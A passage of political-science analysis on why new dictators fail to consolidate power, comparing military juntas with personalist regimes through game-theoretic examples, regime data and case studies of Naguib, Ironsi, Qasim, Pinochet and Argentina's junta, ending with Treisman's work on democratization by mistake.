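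The opposite mistake is also hard to see. A ruler may fail to dismiss a rival during the few months when he could do so safely, and be overthrown by him three years later. By then the rival is strong and both men have good reason to be afraid, so the coup looks like the result of distrust. Only evidence from the earlier period would show that the ruler had missed a better option.

News reports introduce another bias, because purges that backfire are easier to find in them than purges that work. This makes rulers look less skilful than they are. If a ruler quietly sends a dangerous general to an embassy abroad, journalists may never learn why. If the general responds with a coup, they will probably report both the dismissal and the coup.

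Governments also invent plots to justify arrests. Sudduth tried to address this by checking whether accounts of purges rested on more than official statements, but had to exclude ten countries, including North Korea and Afghanistan, because there was too little information about them. In the most secretive dictatorships, even a large purge may leave too little evidence to judge the ruler's reasons.

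## Why do juntas and one-man regimes break down differently?

A ruler's allies are less likely to fight to the end if they can live safely without power. Army officers often can, because they can return to the army, but the followers of a personalist ruler usually have no safe position to return to.

### Why officers can return to barracks

*What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (Geddes 1999) sorted dictatorships into military, single-party and personalist regimes, plus hybrids of the three. In a military regime, a group of officers chooses the ruler and influences policy. A general who has freed himself from the other officers' control counts as a personalist ruler, even if he still wears a uniform.

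Geddes argued that most professional officers care more about the army's survival and unity than about who governs. The worst outcome for them is a war between parts of the army. In one of her examples, a minority of officers would like to seize power and the majority would rather not:

| What happens | Value to the majority | Value to the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Both seize power | 4 | 5 |
| Both stay in barracks | 5 | 4 |
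| Only the minority attempts a coup | 3 | −20 |
| Only the majority seizes power | 0 | −10 |

Once the minority has started a coup, the majority gets more from joining (4) than from resisting (3). But the minority gains from starting one only if it is nearly certain that the majority will join. If p is the probability that the majority joins, the minority's expected payoff from a coup is 5p − 20(1 − p), which is more than the 4 it gets from staying in the barracks only when p is above 0.96.

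In Niger, the presidential guard detained the president on 26 July 2023, and the army command endorsed the coup the next day, saying it wanted to avoid fighting between the forces. Plotters in Spain hoped for a similar endorsement in 1981, but King Juan Carlos telephoned senior commanders and said he would resist. Many officers who might have gone along with the coup then opposed it, partly because they expected others to.

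The same reasoning applies to officers who already govern. If they quarrel and the majority wants to leave office, a minority ruling alone would get −20, so it leaves too and gets 4. Most officers keep their rank and careers, and nervous civilian governments often raise their pay and budgets.

Unlike soldiers, members of a ruling party have no barracks to return to, but their leader has little reason to throw them out. In Geddes's example, the leader's faction gets a payoff of 10 if it shares office with a rival faction and 9 if it rules alone. A personalist ruler's faction may gain by excluding rivals, because it then shares the money with fewer people. The excluded may face poverty, exile, prison or murder. Those still inside know this could happen to them, but they support the ruler because they would probably lose everything if he fell.

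### How long the regimes last and how they end

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, later presented data on 280 regimes from 1946 to 2010. The first two rows below come from Geddes's 1999 article, and the last two come from the later data.

| | Military | Personalist | Ruling party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of regimes that had ended | 8.8 years | 15.1 years | 22.7 years |
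| Share that ended in an average five-year period | 35% | 20% | 8% |
| Share of endings that involved coercion | Under half | Over 80% | Over 60% |
| Ousted rulers killed, jailed or exiled | Between the other two | 69% | 37% |

Coercion here includes coups, uprisings, insurgencies and invasions. *Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright 2014) puts the personalist figure even higher, at over 90 percent.

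A military regime often survives the fall of its ruler. Each year about 13 percent of military regimes collapsed, but 16 to 20 percent of their leaders lost office, depending on the data. With a constant 18 percent risk of losing office each year, a junta's leader would have a 37 percent chance of lasting five years.

The gap in duration between military and personalist regimes is less certain than the table suggests. In the later data, the median for both was eight years. A few very long regimes can raise an average without affecting the median much. For example, five regimes lasting 3, 5, 8, 20 and 39 years have an average of 15 years but a median of 8. In 1999 Geddes also left out regimes that lasted less than three years, most of them military. Eric Nordlinger, who included them, found that military regimes lasted five years on average.

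Sorting regimes by type can also make personalist rule look more durable than it is. Geddes classified regimes that changed character by their later, usually more stable period. Suppose half of all officers who seize power last 4 years and the other half last 16, whatever they do, and that a ruler needs 6 years to marginalise his colleagues. Only the second group could count as personalist, so personalist regimes would seem to last four times as long even if personal power did nothing to help rulers survive in office.

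Findings also depend on how researchers define military rule. A rival dataset classifies a dictatorship as military if its leader ever served in the armed forces. It counts 1,737 country-years of military rule between 1946 and 2008, while Geddes and her co-authors count 575. Idi Amin's Uganda is military in the rival dataset and personalist in theirs. This difference explains why one study found that military dictators meet the worst fates after losing power, while others found that personalist rulers do.

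The research on failed coups uses yearly scores of personal power, so it doesn't need to give each regime one fixed label. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Ruling Society*, still find that personalization makes military-led dictatorships last longer but party-led ones end sooner.

### Unity before the coup

Members of most juntas start out with fairly equal power. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) argue in *Power Concentration* that the leader is more likely to dominate his colleagues if they were already divided when they took power.

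Suppose a ruler has 90 to distribute and needs the support of two of his three commanders. If the three bargain together and can credibly threaten to overthrow him, they might obtain 60 in total. If they distrust one another, he can offer each 5. All three accept, because any two are enough to keep the ruler in office, so a commander who refuses gets nothing.

Islam Karimov, who ruled Uzbekistan until his death in 2016, treated the country's regional clans in this way. In 1998 he dismissed the most powerful clan leader, Ismoil Jurabekov, but reinstated him a few months later, after an assassination attempt that observers attributed to Jurabekov. Other clans posed no such threat, and Karimov reduced their shares one by one without losing the support of the rest.

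Researchers can't measure an army's unity directly, so *Power Concentration* treats an army as highly factionalised if the regime's first dictator was a major or below when he took power. Junior officers also lead coups in disciplined armies, but they then hand the top post to a senior officer because they don't expect other senior officers to obey a junior one. The chapter also counts an army as highly factionalised if an unarmed uprising brought the regime to power, because a united army would probably have stopped the uprising or taken over itself. Of the first dictators who faced a highly factionalised army, 54 percent increased their personal power in their first three years, compared with 38 percent of the others. A party that existed before the takeover seems to restrain the ruler, as 32 percent of first dictators with such a party increased their power, compared with 47 percent of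 those without one.

These are simple comparisons, and captains who seize power may differ from generals in ways other than how united their armies were. But the researchers measured unity before the takeover, so the dictator's later purges can't have caused the divisions.

A divided army is dangerous for the ruler as well. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Dictatorial Survival Strategies in Challenging Conditions*, point out that allies in such an army can't promise that their own subordinates will stay loyal. The ruler may give three generals everything he promised them and still be overthrown by a captain none of them controls. Judging the generals better would not prevent this. Many rulers in this position create a civilian party to counterbalance the army, and those who do so last longer and face fewer coups.

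### Argentina: an equal share for each service

Argentina's armed forces negotiated for months before they overthrew President Isabel Perón on 24 March 1976. The commanders of the army, navy and air force formed the junta, which appointed the president and could remove him. Each service received two ministries, while civilians ran the ministries of economy and education. Each service also named three of the nine members of a commission that reviewed new laws, and the services divided the provincial governorships among themselves.

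Each commander promised not to take over the others' share, and each could protect his own because he had troops and officers whom the other services could not easily dismiss. The main threat to this arrangement was General Jorge Videla, who was both president and commander of the army. According to Geddes, he tried to go back on an agreement to rotate the presidency. He gave up the army command in 1978 but remained president until March 1981, when General Roberto Viola succeeded him.

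The junta removed Viola that December, after less than nine months. His replacement, General Leopoldo Galtieri, kept command of the army, so one man again held both posts. The bargain had prevented a personal dictatorship, but it gave presidents no security and made government so cumbersome that decisions sometimes almost stopped.

After Argentina lost the Falklands War in June 1982, Galtieri fell. The army chose the next president without the agreement of the navy and air force, and both withdrew from the junta. The officers held elections in October 1983 and handed over power that December. Geddes's theory predicts a split followed by a return to barracks, although military defeat would have weakened any government. Leaving office was not safe for the men at the top. In 1985 a civilian court sentenced Videla and the navy's former commander, Admiral Emilio Massera, to life in prison.

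### Chile: one commander rises above the rest

The Chilean junta that took power on 11 September 1973 consisted of the commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police. They informally agreed to rotate the leadership. General Augusto Pinochet of the army went first because he was the most senior and because his colleagues thought he was wooden, rule-abiding and therefore safe.

The rotation never happened. In June 1974 a decree gave Pinochet executive power, and by the end of the year he had the title of president. In return, the junta kept the power to make laws and amend the constitution, which it could use only if all four members agreed. Each commander therefore had a veto, backed by his control of his own service.

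Geddes and colleagues note that Pinochet's continued command of the army let him decide its promotions and retirements for 16 years, and that within a few years he had a highly loyal officer corps. He also used a new secret police force to watch the military. Because Pinochet was their commander, the army's discipline obliged officers to obey him, when it should have helped them bargain with a ruler as a group.

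General Gustavo Leigh of the air force opposed Pinochet's growing power and called for a timetable for returning to civilian rule. On 24 July 1978 the other three members removed him from the junta, and most of the air force's generals left with him. Leigh's veto protected him only while the navy and police commanders were willing to defend it.

Yet the junta went on making laws, and Pinochet still needed the other commanders' agreement to change the constitution. The 1980 constitution called for a vote in 1988 on whether the junta's candidate should rule for another eight years. The commanders nominated Pinochet, and he lost on 5 October. That night Leigh's successor, General Fernando Matthei, told reporters that the opposition had won, and the other commanders refused to give Pinochet emergency powers. Pinochet left the presidency in March 1990 but commanded the army until 1998.

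The commanders had misjudged Pinochet, but judging character is an unreliable safeguard. Brazil's officers chose General Humberto Castello Branco in 1964 for much the same reasons, and he did not try to become a personal ruler. Juntas often insist that the new president retire from active duty, and Chile's might have been safer had it done so. A good adviser could have pointed this out in 1973. But Pinochet might have refused, and he led the largest of the four forces.

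### Whether more allies make a ruler safer

The navy and police commanders let Pinochet remove Leigh even though this made it easier for him to act against them. They may have agreed with Pinochet, or each may have hoped that the other would object. The 2026 study of free riding among elites argues that this kind of free riding gets worse as the number of powerful insiders grows. Selectorate theory implies the opposite, because a ruler who depends on more people has to give up more of his revenue.

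Suppose every general values stopping a power grab at 100, and any one of them can stop it but loses 20 by doing so. A general who acts gets 80, while one who waits gets 100 if someone else acts and nothing if nobody does. He is indifferent between the two when there is a 20 percent chance that all the others will wait. With two generals, each therefore waits 20 percent of the time, and the ruler succeeds only when both wait, which happens 4 percent of the time. With ten generals, each waits about 84 percent of the time.

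| Number of generals | Ruler succeeds if each general waits half the time regardless | Ruler succeeds if each can leave the task to others |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 4% |
| 5 | 3% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |

Adding allies restrains the ruler more only if it doesn't reduce their willingness to act too much. In this example, one willing general is enough. If four were needed, they would also have to find one another without being caught.

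The 2026 study tested the argument by counting regime insiders' attempts since 1946 to replace a dictator while keeping the regime. Officers made fewer attempts where the ruling party was stronger, and party leaders made fewer where the army was stronger. Party leaders made more attempts where the army relied heavily on armoured vehicles, which are slow and hard to use in a quick coup. This fits the theory, since party leaders can't leave the task to officers who would find it too difficult.

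Rivalry could produce much of the same pattern. The study acknowledges that generals may do nothing because they fear party leaders will side with the ruler. A strong party may also restrain the ruler without a coup, which gives officers less reason to attempt one. The test compares the strength of two groups, so it provides little evidence about whether ten generals are more passive than three.

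### Military governments since 2020

Five colonels led the coup in Mali in August 2020. On 24 May 2021 Bah N'Daw, the interim president they had installed, left two of them out of a new cabinet. Soldiers arrested him the same day, and the colonels' leader, Assimi Goïta, became president. A small, united group had defended its members, which fits both the free-riding argument and the argument about unity. But this was an easy test, because N'Daw had no troops of his own and the colonels risked little by resisting him.

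Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba seized power in Burkina Faso in January 2022. On 12 September he dismissed his defence minister and took the post himself, and on 30 September Captain Ibrahim Traoré overthrew him. Traoré's group complained that Damiba had refused to reorganise the army to fight jihadist insurgents, so the dismissal may not have provoked the coup. A divided army explains his fall better than the number of his allies does, because a captain with enough support could remove him whatever the senior officers had promised. The case also shows a weakness in using a coup leader's rank to measure the army's unity. By that measure, the army would not have counted as highly factionalised when Damiba took power, but it would have when Traoré did eight months later.

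General Tchiani replaced General Barmou in Niger two weeks after the mutiny of August 2026, which is closer to the kind of move that free riding would make easier. The other generals had reason to worry about a ruler who could dismiss his top commander without explanation. But they may have blamed Barmou for the mutiny, or wanted his job. They may also have feared that another split would set soldiers against one another. In that case, they would have kept quiet to protect the army, even if none of them expected anyone else to act.

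## Did Naguib, Ironsi and Qasim fall through misjudgment?

Muhammad Naguib of Egypt, Johnson Aguiyi-Ironsi of Nigeria and Abd al-Karim Qasim of Iraq each led a new military government until fellow officers removed him. Historians have blamed each of them for serious mistakes. One can test whether those mistakes caused their falls by asking what forces each man controlled, what he knew, which feasible alternative looked better at the time, and whether his rivals would have believed a promise to share power.

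### Naguib, a president without troops

In July 1952 a secret group called the Free Officers overthrew King Farouk of Egypt. Lieutenant Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser had organised the group, but he and his friends were young and unknown. Naguib was a 51-year-old major general and a hero of the 1948 war with Israel. The Free Officers had already backed him in an election at the Cairo officers' club, which EBSCO treats as a sign that they wanted a reputable figure on their side. He became chairman of their Revolutionary Command Council and, in June 1953, president of the new republic.

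Naguib gave up the war ministry and command of the armed forces when he became president. Abdel Hakim Amer, Nasser's closest friend, became the new commander. Pinochet, by contrast, kept command of Chile's army throughout his presidency.

Naguib resigned in February 1954, after months of lending his name to decisions that younger men had made. The best evidence of who controlled the army then is a cable from the American ambassador. Caffery (1954), in *The Ambassador in Egypt (Caffery) to the Department of State*, reported on 27 February that young cavalry officers had gone to Nasser the night before to demand Naguib's return. Khaled Mohieddin, a council member who took their side, saw Naguib at about one in the morning, and the two quickly agreed that Naguib would be president again, with Mohieddin as prime minister, and that they would restore constitutional government. Other Free Officers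 then arrested Mohieddin and 41 cavalry officers and took Naguib to an artillery mess. According to Caffery's information, the artillery, the air force and the infantry all supported the council.

Time's *Egypt* describes field guns trained on the cavalry barracks at dawn. But crowds came out into the streets of Cairo, and the council restored Naguib to the presidency. He therefore had the sympathy of one branch of the army and much public affection.

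He didn't use that affection to demand more power. The Muslim Brothers led some 50,000 people to the square below his office and called on him to free prisoners and remove the military from government. Time reported that he assured the crowd everything would go in the right direction, and it dispersed. He could have insisted that the council give him back command of the army. But if Caffery's information was right, most of the army would have fought for the council, and Naguib could have started a civil war and lost it by making that demand.

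Naguib also became prime minister on 8 March. On 25 March the council announced that it would dissolve itself in July and let political parties return. Time's *Egypt Nasser v Naguib* reports that transport workers then went on strike, officers sat down in their barracks, policemen vowed not to guard the elections, and warships left Alexandria until the council agreed to stay in power. According to Mohieddin's later account, Nasser told him that he, Nasser, had paid for the transport strike. The council reversed its decision, and in April Nasser took over as prime minister. In November, after a Muslim Brother tried to shoot Nasser, the council accused Naguib of links with the Brotherhood, removed him and put him under house arrest.

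Naguib knew from February that the council wanted to be rid of him. He may have overestimated how far his popularity would protect him, but he had some grounds for believing it would. CIA analysts judged in *The Developments in Egypt* that Nasser and the council were unpopular and that some groups in the cavalry and artillery opposed them. But they also thought Naguib was losing his health and prestige.

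Naguib had little to offer the council in exchange for its support. Elections would probably have brought back the Wafd, Egypt's largest party, whose leaders the officers had driven out of politics. Naguib could promise the officers that nobody would put them on trial, but he couldn't bind an elected parliament to that promise. The council's concessions to him were no more reliable. It took him back while the cavalry was restless and crowds filled the streets, and it could remove him once it had dealt with both.

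The victors had good reason to portray Naguib as a figurehead. *Nasser's Blessed Movement*, a review of Joel Gordon's history of these years, notes that nearly all the literature accepts the Free Officers' misleading version of events. But Caffery sent his cable before anyone knew who would win, and it also suggests that Naguib had few troops behind him. Naguib looks less like a dictator who failed to consolidate power than like a member of a ruling coalition purged by its real leader.

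### Ironsi, the general who inherited a coup

On 15 January 1966 a group of Nigerian army majors, most of them Igbo from the east, killed the prime minister, two regional premiers and several of the army's top officers. The prime minister and many of the other victims were northerners. According to Omoigui's *Operation 'Aure'*, the coup succeeded in the northern capital, Kaduna, but failed in Lagos and Ibadan and barely took place in Benin and Enugu. Ironsi, the army's commander, had not planned the coup, but he was also Igbo. The surviving civilian leaders handed him the government on 16 January.

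Many accounts credit Ironsi with putting down the coup, but Awoyokun (2016), drawing on British diplomatic and intelligence files in *Nigeria’s first coup, Biafra*, credits Yakubu Gowon in Lagos and David Ejoor in Enugu. If that is right, Ironsi depended on other men's troops from his first day in office. Most of the infantry were northerners who had just seen Igbo officers murder their commanders, so Ironsi couldn't count on them to defend him, even though he commanded the whole army.

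Ironsi had plenty of warning. A column in BusinessDay recounts that Murtala Muhammed, a senior northern officer, openly called him a fool, and that Hassan Katsina, the military governor of the north, said a northern coup would be bloody and take place in broad daylight. Young officers on a course in Kaduna wrote anonymously to Gowon, threatening to act if their northern seniors didn't. Ironsi's deputy, Babafemi Ogundipe, led a security review, but the government did nothing to prevent a coup.

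Northern soldiers resented the January killings, the failure to try the killers, the promotion of Igbo officers, and rumours that Ironsi favoured his own people, according to a George Washington University summary of the historian Max Siollun's account. Ironsi could do nothing about the killings and only a little about the rumours, but he could have tried the majors, who were in prison.

Nigerians still argue about why he hadn't. Another column in BusinessDay cites Ruth First's book *The Barrel of a Gun* as evidence that Ironsi planned to court-martial the majors in August and then postponed the trial until October. It also quotes Katsina as saying the Supreme Military Council's minutes recorded the October deadline. Katsina sat on that council as a governor. If he knew about the planned trial and still talked of a coup, the plan evidently hadn't reassured him. Ordinary northern soldiers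 had no access to the minutes, so a postponed trial looked the same to them as no trial.

A trial was also risky. Many southerners regarded the majors as heroes, and one of the majors' leaders, Chukwuma Nzeogwu, had given up control of the north only after asking for safe conduct and freedom from prosecution. Suppose that without a trial Ironsi had a 50 percent chance of falling to a northern coup within the year and a 5 percent chance of falling to a southern one. If a trial cut the northern risk to 35 percent and raised the southern risk to 15 percent, his total risk would fall from 55 percent to 50. The trial would be the better choice, but it would save only five such rulers in a hundred. If it raised the southern risk to 25 percent instead, he would be safer without it.

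Decree 34 is harder to defend. On 24 May Ironsi abolished Nigeria's four regions and merged their civil services, before the group he had appointed to study the constitution had reported. Northerners feared that better-educated southerners would take over their administration, and within days mobs in northern towns were killing Igbos. In June the north's emirs and chiefs demanded that Ironsi withdraw the decree and punish the January plotters. He could have waited for the report without losing much, and he could have withdrawn the decree after the riots.

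Withdrawing the decree might not have saved Ironsi. Gowon, who succeeded him, restored the regions on 31 August, and the worst massacres of Igbos began about a month later. The comparison is imperfect because northern soldiers had carried out their own coup by then, but the decree was clearly not the only source of the violence.

Ironsi did try to calm the north. A Vanguard column describes a decree that made it a crime to display or pass on provocative songs and pictures, and says the authorities arrested an Igbo journalist under it. He also gave northerners powerful posts, making Gowon chief of staff of the army and Muhammed its inspector of signals. Muhammed then became a leader of the conspiracy against him, a clear example of the threat-enhancing effect. Ironsi could hardly have reassured northerners without taking that risk.

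*The Northern Counter-coup of 1966* describes the July coup as a reaction to the January coup, and especially to the murder of the north's most senior politicians. Northern soldiers mutinied on the night of 28 July. In Ibadan, Major Theophilus Danjuma arrested Ironsi and accused him of shielding the January plotters, and soldiers then killed him. Even if Gowon and Katsina had trusted Ironsi completely, they might not have been able to hold back the junior officers who had threatened to act without them.

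### Qasim and the council he never formed

On 14 July 1958 Brigadier Qasim and Colonel Abd al-Salam Arif overthrew the Iraqi monarchy. Their fellow conspirators, who also called themselves Free Officers, expected to govern through a revolutionary council like Egypt's. According to Sorby (2005), in *The Political Climate in Iraq in the Aftermath of the 1958 Revolution*, several of them went to the defence ministry that afternoon to demand one, but Qasim ignored them. He became prime minister, defence minister and commander-in-chief, while many of the others got minor posts, which Sorby calls a grave mistake.

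The bitterness it caused helped set off a revolt in March 1959, led by Colonel Abd al-Wahhab al-Shawwaf in the northern city of Mosul. Sorby (2006), in *Iraq*, explains that Shawwaf had expected a seat on the council and regarded his command in Mosul as exile. Other rebels had different motives, including fear of the communists and, among landowners, hostility to land reform.

Qasim could easily have set up a council in July 1958. The leading officers were of similar age and rank, and none was the undisputed leader, so a council might have helped them hold one another to a bargain. But the dominant group among them favoured Arab unity, and many wanted Iraq to join the United Arab Republic, the union of Egypt and Syria under Nasser. Qasim didn't want this, and a council might have outvoted him and put Arif in his place. The council that Naguib chaired in Egypt had put him under house arrest,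 and five days after the Iraqi coup, Arif visited Nasser in Damascus and reportedly called Qasim the Naguib of the Iraqi revolution.

Qasim dismissed Arif from his military post on 10 September and from the cabinet on 30 September, then tried to send him to Bonn as ambassador. The two men argued about it for a whole day in October, until Arif drew a pistol. Qasim said Arif meant to kill him, while Arif said he had meant to kill himself. Arif left but secretly returned in November, and in February 1959 a court sentenced him to death. Qasim commuted the sentence to life in prison.

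To counter Arif's followers, Qasim turned to the Communist Party, which could fill the streets of Baghdad. He curbed the communists when they grew too strong, then turned back to them when he heard of a new nationalist plot. Historians disagree about whether he had a choice. In *The First Year After the Iraqi Revolution*, Sorby (2007) draws on the historian Hanna Batatu to argue that Qasim could hardly have acted otherwise, because few officers firmly supported him and the moderate National Democratic Party had too small a following. Country Studies similarly attributes his ambiguous policies to his weak support in the army. Majid Khadduri, another historian of the period, emphasises that, as a result, nobody trusted Qasim in the end.

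These judgments are compatible. Qasim stayed in power for four and a half years by playing his rivals off against each other, but this made it steadily harder to reach a lasting agreement with any of them. Some of his choices also weren't needed to keep the balance. In September 1959 he executed nationalist officers who had opposed him, and Sorby thinks he might have kept the balance if he had spared them.

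In June 1961 Qasim claimed newly independent Kuwait as part of Iraq, and British troops and then an Arab force went to protect it. Sorby (2008), in *Iraq*, says the affair shattered his prestige and isolated him from other Arab governments, but it had no obvious direct part in the coup. The Kurdish revolt that began that September mattered more, because by early 1963 two-thirds of the army was in Kurdistan. Qasim offered the rebels an amnesty and compensation in November 1961 and again in March 1962. They might have accepted such terms the previous summer, but by then they were doing well and wanted more. In the winter before the coup, Kurdish party leaders were negotiating with the Arab nationalists of the Baath Party, who were plotting against Qasim, and offered them a ceasefire if he fell.

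### Whether mercy was a mistake

In the autumn of 1961 Qasim freed Arif and the others his special court had convicted of plotting. (Country Studies dates Arif's pardon to December 1962.) Some returned to government posts and military commands. Sorby (2008), in *The 14th Ramadän Coup in Iraq*, writes that the amnesties restored the leadership that carried out the coup of 1963 and calls them "possibly not a very wise step".

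Mercy can make a ruler's promises easier to believe. If officers know that he will not kill them, they have less need to kill him first. But mercy also reduces the punishment for a failed coup. Suppose an officer has a 40 percent chance of success, values success at 50, and counts execution as a loss of 100. A coup is worth 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 100 = −40 to him, so he stays loyal. If he expects only a few years in prison, which he counts as a loss of 20, a coup is worth 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 20 = 8, and he tries it.

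Fear has the opposite effect on an officer who believes the ruler has already found him out, because if he expects to be shot anyway, he has little to lose by acting at once. A ruler therefore gains most from a reputation for mercy when he is about to arrest conspirators, but he has to show mercy consistently to have one. Qasim had spared Arif but executed the Mosul officers, and he publicly reminded his opponents that he had put rebels to death.

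The timing of the pardons suggests that Qasim issued them out of confidence rather than to strike a bargain. By late 1961 Syria had left its union with Egypt, the Baath Party had split, and no dangerous enemy seemed to remain. Sorby repeats the charitable view that Qasim underestimated how persistent and vengeful the Baathists were. The pardons also didn't amount to a believable deal, because Qasim gave the nationalists as a group no share in decisions and no safeguard against another round of arrests. He could have released the civilians while keeping the most dangerous officers out of the army, which would have looked safer even in 1961.

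### The last week in Baghdad

Qasim had stronger forces than Naguib or Ironsi. More than 2,000 men of his old brigade guarded the defence ministry, and his brother-in-law commanded the division at Rashid Camp, outside Baghdad, where Qasim also kept tanks and fighter aircraft. His intelligence services were good. In January 1963 he learned of a planned coup and retired or detained at least 80 officers, but the leaders escaped. He then discovered a new plan for 25 February, and on 3 February he arrested several of the leaders, including the Baath leader Ali Salih al-Saadi and the officer Salih Mahdi Ammash.

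The arrests had two effects that Qasim evidently didn't expect. Ammash had been confiding in a captain who was one of Qasim's best informants, and once Ammash was detained, the captain learned nothing more. The plotters still free also believed Qasim had a complete list of their names, so they brought the coup forward to 8 February, a Friday in Ramadan, although they controlled very few units. They chose the date out of fear of a purge, as the commitment explanation would predict. But the Baathists had been planning to overthrow Qasim for years, so that fear doesn't explain why they wanted him gone.

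The rebels found most of the tanks at their base without fuel, water or ammunition. They bombed Rashid Camp and the ministry from the air, seized the radio transmitter and announced that Qasim was dead. Qasim spent the morning telephoning his commanders, most of whom promised to help and then waited to see who would win. He twice tried to send a recorded appeal, but the rebels captured the officers who carried it. By early afternoon more than half the ministry's garrison had slipped away.

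Outside, crowds of poor people and communists begged Qasim for weapons. He refused because he believed his own forces could cope and, as an officer, disliked arming civilians. An armed Communist Party might well have threatened him later, but by midday the coup was the more urgent threat. Khadduri also reports that some military experts thought more units would have joined Qasim if he had left the ministry and led an attack. His appearance would also have disproved the report of his death. But a stray bullet could have killed him and ended the resistance at once, and the troops at Rashid Camp didn't even try to break a thin cordon that began with three tanks.

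In the afternoon Qasim tried to negotiate. Arif, whose life he had spared, demanded unconditional surrender. Qasim then asked another rebel commander to let him leave the country, but the commander refused. The next day he asked Arif in person, but Arif and the Baath leaders feared a counter-coup. Qasim couldn't convincingly promise to stay away, and they shot him within about an hour of his arrival.

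### How far each man was to blame

| Ruler | Main reason he fell | Choice most likely to have helped | Confidence in this verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naguib | He had no base of his own in the army | Keeping command of the armed forces in June 1953 | Fairly high |
| Ironsi | Northern distrust, which his decisions made worse | Trying the majors by May and leaving the regions alone | Low to moderate |
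| Qasim | Misjudgment, on top of long-standing distrust | Holding back dangerous officers in 1961 and counterattacking early in 1963 | Moderate |

By March 1954 Naguib probably could not have stayed in power, whatever he chose. Refusing to give up the army command in 1953 might have given him a power base, but Nasser's colleagues might just as easily have removed him a year sooner. Accepting a ceremonial presidency would have been safer than campaigning for elections, but he would have held office without ruling.

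Given what Ironsi knew at the time, Decree 34 was a mistake, and the delay in trying the majors probably was too. It is much harder to say whether better decisions would have saved him. They would have removed two of the northerners' grievances, but not the one over the murders that began the conflict, and he had no force that could have protected him while he tried to win northern soldiers' trust. If records showed that the July plotters committed themselves only after Decree 34, more of the blame for his fall would lie with his own decisions.

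Qasim is the best example of misjudgment because he had troops and warnings and rejected several options. But he is the least typical of new rulers, since he fell in his fifth year. These three men were chosen because they fell, so their cases can't show how often either explanation is right. Even in Qasim's case, a successful counterattack would have stopped only one coup. He would still have had a divided army and a Kurdish war, and fewer people than ever would have believed him.

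## What share of failed consolidations could better strategy have prevented?

Nobody seems to have measured what share of new dictators' failed consolidations would have succeeded if the ruler had chosen better, and we can't infer it from the falls of Naguib, Ironsi and Qasim. The closest systematic attempt is *Democracy by Mistake*, in which the political scientist Daniel Treisman examined how often rulers' errors led to democracy between 1800 and 2015.

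### What counts as a mistake

Treisman defines a mistake as a choice with a lower expected payoff than another feasible one, judged by the objective probabilities. In an essay for Asterisk, he gives the example of a ruler who takes a course with a 10 percent chance of saving his regime when another has a 20 percent chance. Doing nothing can also be a mistake. He doesn't count losing a sensible gamble, picking the least bad option, or giving up power to avoid bloodshed as mistakes.

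A ruler makes what Treisman calls a mistake of information when he reasons well from wrong or imprecise beliefs. He makes a mistake of calculation when his beliefs are accurate but he fails to see which option is best. General Galtieri's invasion of the Falklands looks like a mistake of information, because he thought a British military response "absolutely improbable".

Better strategy can't prevent every mistake caused by bad information. Suppose every report available to the ruler who had to offer his general either 16 or 40 puts the chance that the general is strong at 0.3, but the true figure is 0.7. Offering 16 is then a mistake by Treisman's definition, even though a brilliant adviser with the same reports would have recommended it. Treisman's coding instructions sort mistakes by subject, such as elections or relations with the army, so his totals don't show how many could have been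 avoided by better reasoning alone.

### How often mistakes preceded democracy

Treisman began with 316 episodes that qualified as democratizations under at least one of eight definitions. He excluded 46 in which he could find no real democratic reform, which left 270. Drawing on more than 2,000 sources, he wrote a synopsis of each episode and looked for ten kinds of mistake. He then rated how confident he was that each kind had contributed to the democratization, using a five-point scale from "very probably no" to "very probably yes".

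Treisman (2020), in *Online Appendix to “Democracy by mistake”*, finds that at least one mistake probably or very probably contributed in 67 to 85 percent of cases (74 percent on average), depending on the definition of democratization. The range is 46 to 65 percent if only "very probably" counts, and 69 to 89 percent if "maybe" counts too.

He compared this with five theories in which rulers choose democracy deliberately, for example to prevent a revolution or to win votes from a rival faction. At least one of these theories fitted 22 to 39 percent of cases. A case can fall into both groups, because a ruler may blunder into a crisis and then choose reform as the best way out, as when Pinochet lost a vote he had expected to win and then negotiated protections for the armed forces.

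The 22 to 39 percent doesn't measure how often distrust brings rulers down, because only one of the five theories is mainly about believable promises. In that theory, which fitted 4 to 6 percent of cases, a rich elite gives the poor the vote so that they will believe its promise to share wealth. Even this theory describes an elite that makes a believable promise, which a new ruler with a commitment problem can't do.

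Two kinds of mistake resemble the problems of consolidation. Rulers avoidably alienated the army or security services in 19 to 30 percent of cases, and civilian allies in 12 to 22 percent. General Alfredo Stroessner, who had ruled Paraguay since 1954, angered fellow officers by grooming his son to succeed him. He then reshuffled disloyal officers but left them in command of troops, and they overthrew him in 1989. Treisman counts this as a mistake, and it probably was, but if Stroessner had tried to take away their troops, the officers might have rebelled before he finished.

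### Why mistakes can be common and falls hard to prevent

In Treisman's example, rulers choose between an option that gives them a 10 percent chance of staying in power and one that gives them 20 percent. If 100 rulers all choose the worse option, 90 fall. If all 100 had chosen the better one, 80 would still have fallen. The mistake raised every ruler's risk and so contributed to all 90 falls, but better choices would have prevented only 10 of them, or 11 percent.

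A mistake can also bring forward a fall that was coming anyway. *Causal models in epidemiology* describes the same problem in medicine, where Sander Greenland and James Robins distinguished in 1988 between the cases a cause contributes to and the cases that removing it would prevent. An allergen at work may give someone asthma years before he would otherwise have developed it. Similarly, a ruler who insults a general in March may face a coup that month instead of in December. The insult contributed to the coup, but avoiding it would have kept him in power only nine months longer.

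Doctors who study hospital deaths have found that the share they judge preventable depends heavily on how the question is asked. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, reviewers of 111 deaths in American veterans' hospitals judged that the best possible care could have prevented 22.7 percent of them, but rated only 6 percent as probably or definitely preventable. APSF (2001), a critique published by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, cites the study's finding that only 0.5 percent would have lived another three months with the best care, but dismisses that figure because the point of studying errors is to protect later patients. For a ruler trying to consolidate power, though, the main question is how much longer he would have lasted with a better strategy.

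### The rulers missing from the data

Treisman studied only episodes that moved a country toward democracy, so his data leave out the many cases in which a dictator's allies replaced him with another dictator. In November 1973, for example, hardline Greek officers led by Brigadier Dimitrios Ioannidis overthrew Georgios Papadopoulos, one of the colonels who had seized power in 1967. The 270 episodes exclude this coup because the dictatorship continued, but they include Ioannidis's fall eight months later because civilians took over.

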